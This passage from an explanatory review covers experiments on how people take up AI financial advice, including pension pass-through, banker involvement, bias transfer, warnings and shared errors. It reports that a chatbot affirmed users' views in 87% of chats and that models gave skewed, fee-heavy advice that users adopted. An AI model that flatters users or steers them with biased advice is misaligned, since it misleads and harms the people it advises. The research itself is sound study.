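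By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that, in direct comparisons, people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from a person. The two findings can both be true if people trust an algorithm until they see it make mistakes, which Dietvorst and colleagues allowed may be the case. Their follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. The subject of the advice may also matter. Logg and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for matters of taste such as books, films and jokes. A choice between gambles involves the odds, which are a matter of fact, and caution, which is partly a matter of taste.

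Logg and colleagues measured reliance by the weight on advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that she goes on to cover:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance someone moves from her first answer toward a recommendation. If she plans to keep 20% of her savings in stocks, hears a recommendation of 60% and settles on 36%, she has moved 16 of the 40 percentage points, so the weight is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it. The weight can't be calculated if her first answer already matches the advice, although the advice may still have reassured her.

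### The pension experiment

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, applied this idea to whole portfolios. They recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions leave the investment choices and the risk to the worker. Each participant saw a table of eleven products with their past returns, risk grades and standard deviations, and divided a hypothetical pension between them. They then saw an AI system's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. Choi and colleagues simulated how each final portfolio would grow until the participant was 60, and paid a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won depending on the result.

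Participants were randomly assigned to see one of two recommended portfolios. Choi and colleagues had produced these in spring 2024 by giving the same product table to two OpenAI models, 100 times each, and taking each model's most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo's aggressive portfolio put 30% of the money into one of the two riskiest products and 20% into another high-risk one. GPT-4o's conservative portfolio put 40% into the two safest products and spread the rest over eight others. Based on the table's figures, the aggressive portfolio had an expected annual return of about 6.0% with a standard deviation of 9.6%, compared with 2.9% and 3.3% for the conservative one. The participants' own first portfolios fell between the two, with an expected return of about 4.5% and a standard deviation of about 7.5%.

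Neither recommendation took the reader into account, so cautious and bold savers were equally likely to see the aggressive portfolio. A real user might also get a different answer each time she asked. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common answer in only 32 of 100 attempts, and GPT-4o in only 16.

Pass-through is the share of a difference between two recommendations that shows up in people's final choices. It is easy to calculate when there are only two funds. Suppose one group hears a recommendation of 60% in stocks and another hears 20%, and they choose 45% and 30% on average. The advice differed by 40 percentage points and the choices by 15, so pass-through is 15/40, or about 38%. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the two groups would have made about the same choices on average if they had heard the same advice, so the difference in advice must have caused the difference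 in choices.

With eleven products, Choi and colleagues needed a single scale. They drew a line from the conservative portfolio C to the aggressive portfolio A and gave every portfolio p a position along it:

a(p) = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, and |A − C|² is the sum of the squared differences between A and C. The conservative portfolio scores 0, the aggressive one scores 1, and a 50/50 mix scores ½. Scores can fall outside this range. For example, someone who puts everything into the safest product scores −0.44.

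After adjusting for where people started, Choi and colleagues found that the group given the aggressive recommendation ended up 0.37 further along the line than the other group (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43). So about 37% of the difference between the recommendations passed through to people's portfolios. The table breaks this down. The Sharpe ratio in the last row is a portfolio's expected return minus that of a safe product, divided by the portfolio's standard deviation.

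| | Aggressive minus conservative advice | Resulting difference in final portfolios | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return (points a year) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 39% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 6.3 | 2.1 | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products (points) | 40 | 13.7 | 34% |
| Share in low-risk products (points) | −20 | −7.7 | 39% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | 0.01 | None detectable |

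Over 15 years, the extra 1.2 points a year from a single screen of advice would leave a saver with nearly a fifth more money on average and a wider range of possible results.

Most people partly followed the recommendation. Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved toward the advice. On average they made about half of the suggested change, a weight on advice of 0.51. They also made changes the advice had not suggested. Second thoughts alone don't explain the revisions, because the changes in a participant's portfolio tracked the recommendation she saw and were unrelated to the one she did not see.

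Half of the participants also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect, since its margin of error runs from a slight reduction in pass-through to an increase of about 20 points. The explanations were general remarks about balancing growth and stability, and a reason that referred to the participant's own situation might have more effect.

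Some people overrated their first portfolio. 27% said it had offered a higher return and lower risk than the recommendation, which was true for only 3%. Those who wrongly believed this changed their portfolios as much as others did, but closed only 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Choi and colleagues asked the question after people had decided, so some participants may have formed the belief to justify ignoring the advice.

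The 37% is based on two particular portfolios and a hypothetical pension. The recommendation was still on the screen when people chose, so the figure doesn't measure any influence that lasts after the advice has stopped. The recommendations also came from 2024 models. Newer models may recommend different portfolios, and people may trust them more or less.

### Adding a banker

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether people follow an AI system's advice more when a human is involved. Working with a large German savings bank in 2021, before chatbots were common, they trained a neural network to predict whether borrowers would repay personal loans. Its predictions were right 73% of the time. The system recommended investing in a loan if the expected payoff was higher than keeping the money, so its advice was risk neutral. Twenty-seven of the bank's advisers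 then judged loans using the system's risk ratings. Their final recommendations differed from the system's but were about equally accurate.

Research assistants approached customers in two branches and offered them €100 to invest or keep for each of ten real loans. The customers decided, received advice and decided again. A lottery picked at least one customer in ten to be paid for one of these decisions. Yang and colleagues analysed the choices of 130 customers in three groups. One group received advice from the AI system, another from a banker who had worked with the system, and the third from the same banker but without hearing about the AI.

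On the four loans where the system and the bankers gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone and 79% of the time when a banker was involved. Over all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 15.5 percentage points. Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew the banker had used AI. This suggests that customers responded to the banker and did not think a human and a machine together would be more accurate.

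The banker made a bigger difference on riskier loans (21 points) than on safer ones (9 points). Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people turn to a human for comfort when they feel unsure. The two estimates are imprecise, so the true effects may not differ.

In the bank, the groups had received slightly different descriptions of their adviser. Yang and colleagues removed this difference in an online version in 2024, giving everyone the same advice and telling them it was correct in about 70% of cases. The 87 participants they analysed matched the advice 71% of the time if a banker was involved and 65% of the time if not. The raw gap could be due to chance, but it was clearer after adjusting for participants' first decisions and other characteristics. Telling people that two advisers are equally accurate may therefore not be enough to make them follow both equally. Questionnaire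 answers suggested that emotional trust in the banker was the main reason for the gap.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, partly to protect the public. The bank experiment suggests that involving a human can also make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. A bank that wants savers to pick a particular account would benefit from this added persuasiveness whether or not the advice suited them.

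### Trusting an adviser without following it

People can also think highly of a machine's advice and still not act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The final sample was 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

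Participants in this experiment divided money rather than choosing between gambles. No division was riskier than another, and the lottery decided only whether the researchers would carry out a person's decision. The experiment is still useful here because it measured people's opinion of the adviser separately from their behaviour.

Participants rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for a human, and more often gave facts and reasons. But participants who had talked to the chatbot donated £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who had talked to a person and £30.40 for those who had decided alone. None of these differences in donations is statistically significant. The results are compatible with the chatbot having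 reduced donations by as much as about £10 or raised them by as much as about £1.

The two kinds of adviser had similar effects partly because they gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the chatbot's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, a gap too small to make much difference to people's choices. In the pension experiment, by contrast, Choi and colleagues chose two recommendations that were far apart.

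The chatbot's suggestions also seem to have depended on the user. When Maier and colleagues asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. A model that adapts to people in this way may influence them less than its own answers suggest, which makes it hard to predict a chatbot's effect on investors from the gambles it picks when tested alone.

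### Following advice and deciding better

All of these experiments measured how far people moved toward advice. Whether moving toward it improved their decisions depends on how good the advice was and what counts as a better decision.

In the bank, moving toward the advice increased customers' earnings. The recommendations were correct for seven of the ten loans, meaning that the borrower repaid when the advice was to invest and defaulted when the advice was not to. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers who heard from a banker and AI earned about 45% more than those who heard from AI alone. The estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives payoffs close to zero a lot of weight, so the average customer did not necessarily earn 45% more euros. They also warn that a banker's involvement could harm customers if the AI's predictions were unreliable, because people would follow bad advice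 more closely.

The system's advice was risk neutral, so a cautious customer who declined to make a loan it had recommended may still have chosen well for herself. In the experiment, her choice would count as ignoring the advice, and if the borrower repaid, she would also have earned less than by lending.

The pension savers took different amounts of risk depending on the advice they saw, but the two groups ended with similar Sharpe ratios. Participants' ratios rose slightly after the advice, but Choi and colleagues assumed that the products' returns were uncorrelated. If each pair of products instead has a correlation of 0.2, the gain disappears and the aggressive recommendation has the better ratio. A Sharpe ratio also can't show how much risk someone should take. A person who moves half of her pension from a safe product to a risky one may keep the same ratio and be much worse off by her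 own standards.

Studies of robo-advisers, automated services that build or manage portfolios, report more favourable results. Choi and colleagues contrast their results with those of Rossi and Utkus (2024), who found that robo-advice improved diversification and risk-adjusted performance, especially for investors whose portfolios had been poorly diversified. One likely reason for the difference is that a service that manages the money can carry out its whole plan, while people who follow a recommendation halfway keep much of their old portfolio. Another is that robo-advisers are specialised products with a continuing relationship to the client, whereas the pension savers saw a single answer from a general-purpose model. Bianchi and Brière (2026) studied robo-advice in employee savings plans and found that it made investors pay more attention and trade more, though more trading could be good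 or bad for them.

People also seem to adjust poorly to the quality of advice. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), who found that when people combine their own forecast with an algorithm's, the weight they give the algorithm depends only weakly on which forecast is more informative. This habit can help or harm them. Suppose a person always moves halfway from her own estimate to the algorithm's, and both estimates are unbiased with uncorrelated errors. Her average squared error falls if the algorithm's typical error is less than about 1.7 times her own, and rises if it is more. This calculation applies only to estimates with a true value, such as the chance that a borrower will default, and not to how much risk to take.

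An experiment in which a chatbot helped people with a gamble shows why the two should be kept apart. Bagnari de Seabra (2024), in *AI and Decision-Making Under Risk*, a master's thesis, asked 138 people to decide how many cards to turn over when one of the cards hid a bomb. Each card earned money, but finding the bomb lost everything. With n cards, someone who turns over k of them avoids the bomb with probability 1 − k/n, so her average winnings are

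k × (1 − k/n)

cards' worth of money. This is highest when she turns over half of the cards. Among people who could consult a chatbot, 28% made this risk-neutral choice, compared with 6% of those who could not.

The thesis describes this as a move toward rational decision-making, but risk neutrality doesn't suit everyone. Someone with square-root utility and no other money should turn over only a third of the cards. With 100 cards worth a dollar each, turning over 33 has a certainty equivalent of about $14.80 for her, compared with $12.50 for turning over 50, so if the chatbot persuaded her to choose 50, it made her choice worse.

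The thesis also reports that people who hit the bomb in the first round became more cautious in the second if they were on their own, but not if they had the chatbot. This effect of the chatbot looks more like an improvement, because the loss gave people no information about where the next bomb was. The chatbot may have helped them see this, or, as Bagnari de Seabra suggests, sharing the decision with it may have made them feel less responsible for the outcome. The study is small, and a larger experiment would need to separate these explanations.

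### When outcomes are hard to predict

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found that the less predictable outcomes were, the less willing people were to use even the best possible algorithm. The paper reports nine studies with 4,820 participants.

Their explanation is that people care a lot about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one, and much less about the difference between a bad forecast and a slightly worse one. Suppose someone's dissatisfaction with a forecast is the square root of its error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 gives her a dissatisfaction of 2. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half gives her

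½ × 0 + ½ × √10 ≈ 1.6

so she prefers the human, although his average error is 5. She is risk seeking about accuracy, and she may be cautious about money at the same time.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's, in tasks that were more or less predictable. The algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but its chance of being exactly right fell as the task became less predictable, as any forecaster's would. People then became more likely to rely on themselves, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they had a better chance of a perfect answer. In another experiment, people paid more to upgrade to a forecasting model with a higher chance of being perfect than to other models with the same average performance and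 expected earnings.

People can therefore reject the algorithm because of both a preference and a belief. Wanting a chance to be exactly right is consistent with expected utility theory, though it can cost them money when pay depends on average accuracy. They may also believe that they are more likely than the algorithm to be exactly right, which a system can check by showing how often each has been. Someone who still prefers her own predictions after seeing those figures has made an informed choice. This behavior doesn't require a dislike of machines, since people also preferred a chance of an exactly right forecast when both forecasters were models.

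*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies of how people make and judge predictions. People tended to predict the most likely outcome instead of the average, and to avoid predicting values that could not occur. For example, if a random number generator's outputs average 3.2 but its most common output is 5, a statistician who wants to minimise squared error would predict 3.2, while someone who wants the best chance of being right would predict 5.

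This may be another reason people distrust expected values. The saver expected to end up with either $22,500 or $2,500, so the chatbot's average of $12,500, read as a prediction, was certain to be wrong by $10,000. She could ignore it for that reason even if she wasn't averse to risk or algorithms. A chatbot that gave her both outcomes and their chances would avoid the misunderstanding.

### When the odds are unknown

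An unpredictable outcome can still have known odds, as a coin flip does. There is little evidence on how people respond to machines when the odds themselves are unknown, and most of it is indirect.

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) varied whether people knew the exact risk when deciding whether to use an AI system at all. Their 610 participants chose between a standard basket of products, worth 20 coins, and one personalised by an AI system, worth 35. Those who chose the AI's basket risked losing 30 coins later. Some participants knew that the chance of this loss was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the AI's basket is worth 35 − 9 = 26 coins on average. At 50%, it is worth 20, the same as the standard basket. So even someone who assumes the worst, as people seem to do with the Ellsberg urn, would do no worse on average by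 choosing the AI's basket.

In the neutral version, the loss was a surcharge imposed by a lottery. In the other versions, the participant's personal data leaked to a seller's pricing algorithm, which then charged her more. The data were either her gender, age and income or her answers to questions about her preferences. When people knew the odds, about half chose the AI in every version. When they didn't know the odds, 56% chose it in the neutral version, 42% when their preferences could leak and 34% when their demographic details could.

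Ambiguity had no detectable effect by itself, but fewer people used the AI when the odds were unknown and their privacy was at stake. Participants said they would feel more betrayed by a leak than by an unlucky draw, which may be part of the reason. They may also have assumed that a leak was close to 50% likely while treating the lottery as fair. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of ambiguity alone.

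*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) compared how people behave when a human or a machine checks their honesty, and whether ambiguity about the checks matters. Participants privately saw a random number and reported it, earning more for higher numbers but risking a penalty if a check exposed a lie. When they knew how the checks worked, they cheated by about the same amount whether a human or a machine carried them out. When the process was unclear, they cheated more with the machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum. Hidden rules can therefore change how people treat a machine compared with a human, but the machine gave no advice, so the study doesn't show that hidden odds would make people trust a machine's advice less.

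The riskier loans at the savings bank are closer to the saver's situation, because customers had to judge from a few facts about each borrower whether he would repay. They followed the AI more readily when a banker had been involved. But Yang and colleagues did not compare those loans with otherwise identical ones whose chances of default were known, so they could not separate a dislike of ambiguity from a dislike of risk. That would require giving people the same machine recommendation about two gambles that differ only in whether people know the odds. Neither the privacy experiment nor the one on cheating did this, so we cannot tell from them whether the saver, who only guessed that her odds were even, would follow a chatbot more or less closely than she would on a coin flip.

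## How a model's biases pass to the people it advises

Bias transfer means that a person takes on a model's systematic error, either while the model is advising them or after the advice has stopped. Suppose a chatbot puts too much of every portfolio into American shares, and a saver asks it how to invest her $11,000. She takes on its bias only if she adopts some of the advice, and the bias lasts only if she still favours American shares when she invests without the chatbot next year.

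Studies of investment have found that models give skewed advice and that people adopt it. The evidence that people keep making a model's errors after the advice stops comes from a different task, sorting images of cells, in which every ordinary image had a right answer. No published experiment seems to have followed a single bias about risk from a model's advice to a person's later, unaided choices.

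### Skewed advice

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025), in *Biased echoes*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot how nine imaginary investors should each invest $10,000. The investors were 15, 30 or 50 years old and willing to take little, some or a lot of risk. The researchers asked each model about each investor ten times and compared the 270 portfolios with a cheap global index fund of shares.

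| Kind of risk | Models' portfolios | World index fund |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in one country | Over 93% American | 59% American |
| Concentration in a few sectors | More in technology and consumer goods | Less |
| Trend chasing (share in the three most traded stocks of recent months) | Up to 28% | 9% |
| Active management and stock picking | Over 51% | None |
| Fees | Higher | Lower |

Some of these differences are defensible. The prompt gave the amount in dollars, and someone who will spend her savings in America has some reason to hold American shares. Higher fees are harder to defend, because they reduce her return whatever her attitude to risk. Over the next 18 months, ChatGPT's and Gemini's portfolios did about as well as the index fund after adjusting for volatility, while Copilot's did worse. Winder and colleagues attribute the better results to a boom in technology shares,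 which would have hidden the danger of holding so many of them. The first models they tested are now old, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same skews.

An investor could try to use her prompt to correct the advice. When Winder and colleagues told ChatGPT that the investor didn't want to pay management fees, its portfolios still had higher fees than the index fund, and over 48% of the money was in active funds or single stocks. A broader request to avoid common mistakes, such as poor diversification and active management, worked better, removing the excess trend chasing and reducing the American share to about 80%. Asking for socially responsible investments also made the portfolios less American, but it increased active management and fees, moved money into utilities, and led to worse risk-adjusted returns than the index fund's.

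Advice can also be skewed by what it leaves out. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients whose ages, incomes and other traits varied almost independently, and had four OpenAI models divide each client's money among 20 products. They then fitted simpler statistical models that predicted these allocations from the clients' traits. If s is a trait's share of the predictive weight, they measured concentration as

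FC = Σ s²

which is 1 when a single trait decides everything. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocation to shares. One trait with 88% of the weight would be enough to produce roughly that score.

That trait was usually the client's stated risk tolerance. In most of the models it carried 57% to 88% of the weight, while income hardly mattered. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, used a wider range of traits. A model that gives income little weight will recommend nearly the same portfolio to a poor client as to a rich one with the same stated tolerance, though the poor client can afford to lose much less.

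Human advisers have biases too. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, surveyed 190 private-banking advisers and found that they project their own portfolios onto their clients. If an adviser's share of equities was one standard deviation above average, their clients' share tended to be 0.3 standard deviations higher. Older and more experienced advisers did this less. The advisers also chose one of seven portfolios, ranked by risk, for each of ten fictional clients. Those who held more equities were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios.

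A chatbot can show projection, basing its advice to clients on a human adviser's portfolio, when that portfolio is described in its prompt. Baeckström and Matkovskyy gave ChatGPT and Gemini the same fictional clients, with or without a description of a human adviser and his portfolio. With the description, Gemini's riskiest recommendations strongly followed the adviser's holdings, but ChatGPT's did not. Neither model showed projection without the description.

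Both models were more cautious than the human advisers, whose recommendations averaged 3.68 on the seven-step scale. Without the description, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 steps lower and Gemini's was 1.15 steps lower. Baeckström and Matkovskyy estimate that each step down lowers the client's expected return by about one percentage point a year. We can't tell from the gap whose recommendations were wrong, because advisers who copy their own portfolios are a poor standard for what clients need, though Baeckström and Matkovskyy treat the models' caution as a distortion.

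These results are compatible with those in *Biased echoes*. A portfolio can hold few shares and still have almost all of them in American technology companies. An investor who checks only the overall level of risk would miss this concentration.

### From the advice to the choice

Choi and colleagues found that people in the pension experiment took on about 37% of the difference between two recommended portfolios, but neither portfolio was clearly a mistake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested advice that could be clearly wrong. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better whatever their attitude to risk. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just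 as strong when participants knew that a bank had provided it and had an interest in the outcome. Paid human advisers also steered people toward the fund they were promoting, but less effectively.

Participants who chose to invest smaller amounts picked the better fund more than 74% of the time with good advice from the AI, compared with about 28% without advice (University of Bayreuth, 2026). These participants generally knew less about finance than those who invested more, so the people who gain most from good advice may also be the least able to tell when advice is bad.

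People do not automatically follow a model's advice, since the chatbot that Maier and colleagues tested had no detectable effect on donations even though people found it convincing. Outside the laboratory, the Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes investors who took more risk after signing up for an automated advice service. They also earned significantly higher returns, so the extra risk may have suited them.

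### After the advice stops

The best evidence that people keep a model's errors comes from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023). After practising, participants looked at images of tissue, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a fictional disease. Mostly dark cells meant disease for half of the participants, and mostly light cells did for the rest.

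Some participants then saw a recommendation from a simulated AI system above each image. The AI was right about every kind of image except those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, which it always got wrong. In the first experiment, 169 students each classified ten of these images. Students who saw the AI's recommendations got 2.2 wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't.

Two further experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase in the same session. The table shows how often people misclassified the images that the AI got wrong.

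| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then unaided | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: unaided throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then unaided | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: unaided, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. Those who first practised alone and did well still did as badly as the others once they began using it. In the third experiment, about 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

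Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have learned a wrong rule from the AI, or may have stopped looking closely and been slow to start again. A wrong rule could last and spread to new cases, while inattention should wear off. The second phase also included images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 3.7 of these five images in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 for people who hadn't used it yet. This favours a learned rule, though a few minutes of testing can't show how long it lasts.

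Classifying the evenly split images is also the closest task in these experiments to choosing between gambles. Nothing in the image favoured either answer, so people relied on what they had learned from the AI. Someone with no settled preference between two gambles might do the same. But classifying images is a perceptual task, and an attitude to risk may be harder to change than a habit of classifying cells.

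Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the test with 86 medical students. As before, those who had used the AI made more errors than the others, both while using it and afterwards. The disease was still fictional and the students were beginners, so this doesn't show that an experienced doctor or investor would be as easily misled.

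A rough calculation shows how a bias could shrink as it passes from a model to a person's later choices. The models' portfolios were 34 percentage points more American than the index fund. If 37% of that excess reached an investor's portfolio, as in the pension experiment, her portfolio would be about 13 points too American. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, the AI added 29 points to the error rate while it was on and 13 points afterwards, so about 45% of its effect remained. At that rate, her portfolio would still be about 6 points too American when she next invested alone. These figures come from three unrelated tasks, so the calculation is an illustration rather than a prediction.

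### Do warnings help?

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) used the same task to test whether warnings stop people from picking up the bias. In the first experiment, they told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave a third group no figure. The second and third experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table again shows errors on the images the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.

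| Group | First phase | Unaided second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: warned | about 17% | about 14% |
| Experiment 2: not warned | about 30% | about 28% |
| Experiment 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warned, never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

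Warned participants made fewer errors in every comparison, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the first experiment, the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly once the AI was off. In the third, the warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. Afterwards, the warned group's error rate was 15%, which did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24% or the 6% among people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute interpret this as evidence that the warning reduced the bias that remained after people stopped using the AI. The second experiment supports that interpretation, but the third experiment's results alone are also consistent with the warning having very little effect.

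The warnings also had no clear effect on the evenly split images. With or without a warning, people who had used the AI tended to classify them in the direction of its bias. If risky choices resemble those images, a general warning will not help much.

One result from the first experiment suggests why. Participants who had received no figure estimated that 22% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, when 17% were. They knew roughly how often it was wrong but still copied its errors, perhaps because they didn't know which recommendations to distrust. A warning might be more useful if it named the error, such as "This system recommends too many American shares" instead of "AI can make mistakes", because an investor would then know what to check. None of these experiments tested such a warning.

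### Catching someone else's caution

We have better evidence on how people pick up an attitude to risk from each other. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (Pan, Mi and colleagues, 2026), 40 people in Beijing chose between sure amounts and gambles. In between, they watched choices that seemed to come from two other people but were simulated by the researchers. The cautious person gambled about a quarter of the time and the bold one about three quarters. Under the formula used to simulate them, an even chance of winning 40 yuan was worth about 14 yuan to the cautious person and 28 to the bold one.

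Participants moved more toward the cautious person than toward the bold one. Pan and colleagues measured how far a participant's risk attitude shifted for each unit of difference between her attitude and that of the person she watched. The estimate was 0.45 for the cautious person and 0.07 for the bold one, and the second was not clearly different from zero. A replication with 61 new participants, who watched the recorded choices of real people, gave 0.43 and 0.12.

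In a parallel experiment with part of the odds hidden, the 56 participants also moved toward the people they watched, this time in their attitude to ambiguity. A replication with 62 people had the same result. Neither experiment found a reliable difference between the influence of someone who disliked unknown odds and that of someone who liked them. But Pan and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 154 people in each condition to detect a difference as small as the one they first observed.

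If people respond to models in the same way, the caution that Baeckström and Matkovskyy found in ChatGPT and Gemini could spread to users more easily than a taste for risk would. This is only a conjecture, because Pan and colleagues' participants believed they were watching people. They also kept watching during the sessions that measured how their attitude to risk had changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change lasts.

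AI systems may also influence people differently than other people do. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. Interacting with a biased AI amplified their own small bias, but interacting with other humans in the same way did not.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

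A model can make mistakes less often than the people it advises and still leave them worse off, because they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten relatives have $11,000 each and share their losses equally. When they decide for themselves, each has an independent 20% chance this year of making a mistake that costs $10,000. If they all follow the same model, either all of them make the mistake or none does. The table assumes each has square-root utility.

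| | Average loss per person | Chance that at least five err | Certainty equivalent of each person's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent errors, 20% each | $2,000 | 3% | $8,950 |
| One shared error, 20% | $2,000 | 20% | $8,140 |
| One shared error, 15% | $1,500 | 15% | $8,820 |
| One shared error, 10% | $1,000 | 10% | $9,520 |

With a 15% error rate, the model reduces the average loss by a quarter, but each relative is slightly worse off than before. Everyone loses $2,000 when two of the ten err, but when all ten err, nobody has anything left to share and everyone loses $10,000. The model benefits them only if its error rate is below about 14%.

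The argument depends on people sharing losses. A saver who bears her own losses gains from advice with any error rate below 20%, whether or not her neighbours lose money in the same year. In practice, most people borrow from relatives, belong to insurance schemes or own shares whose prices fall when many others sell. A shared error harms them more when these connections are stronger.

The argument also assumes that people's own mistakes are more independent than they are. *Robo Advisers* (2026) lists errors that investors have in common with or without an adviser, including trading too much, holding too many domestic shares and buying whatever has recently risen. It also cites Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, who found that human advisers' biases probably produce similar ones in their clients' portfolios. But a popular model can give the same bad advice to millions of people, while a human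 adviser can mislead only their own clients. The advisers in Baeckström and Matkovskyy's survey had an average of 39 clients each.

Existing systems treat many people alike. *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* describes a large service that assigns every investor to one of five paths, which set how risky a portfolio will be over time. In Ross and Lo's study, web search made the portfolios more diversified but also more alike for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios rose from 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is roughly like going from 53% to 60% of their money in the same products.

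People can hold similar portfolios without sharing an error. If a model persuaded everyone to buy the world index fund, they would all lose money when the world's markets fell, but they would have avoided the extra risk of betting on one country. The danger is greater when investors share a risk they could have avoided cheaply, such as the heavy bet on technology that Winder and colleagues found.

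### Is a known bias easier to repair?

The best defence of models is that their biases are easier to find and correct than people's. Ross and Lo presented 1,000 clients to each of four models, which would be impractical with a human adviser. If a developer finds that its model recommends expensive funds, it can correct the advice for every user at once, whereas retraining thousands of human advisers, each with different habits to unlearn, would take years.

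This reply works well for fees, where everyone agrees which direction is better. It is weaker for attitudes to risk, because a developer first has to decide how cautious the model should be. A uniform adjustment may also be inadequate, because Baeckström and Matkovskyy found that the models' recommendations varied less from client to client than the human advisers' did. Moving every recommendation up one step would correct the average but still treat different clients too much alike.

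The reply also assumes that a bias measured in a test will be the same when someone asks for advice. Several results count against that:

- Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Cheerful images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, although the models' stated probabilities hardly changed.
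- *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) found that ChatGPT's loss aversion depended on which study of human loss aversion appeared in its prompt. A study of fewer than 50 people had about as much effect as one of more than 10,000.
- When Baeckström and Matkovskyy removed the description of a human adviser, ChatGPT moved closer to the advisers' recommendations and Gemini moved further away.

A bias that changes with the prompt is harder to repair, but users are also less likely to share it. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had three models choose repeatedly between two options that paid equally often, without telling them the odds. At the most predictable setting, the models chose one option at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, but it wasn't always the same option. Gemini 2.5 chose the one labelled X in 61% of rounds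 overall, so two people using it could each have been advised to stick with a different option, and their losses wouldn't necessarily have coincided.

Fixing the model also doesn't correct errors its users have already learned. In the tissue experiments, people kept making the model's error after its advice stopped. If investors do the same, a later fix won't help someone who learned the error from the model and now invests alone. Good habits may persist too. There is some evidence that investors who adopt an automated adviser also diversify the accounts they still manage themselves.

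To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure how closely users' errors coincide as well as how often they occur. If each of n people errs with probability p, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the share of people who err in a given year has a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ) ).

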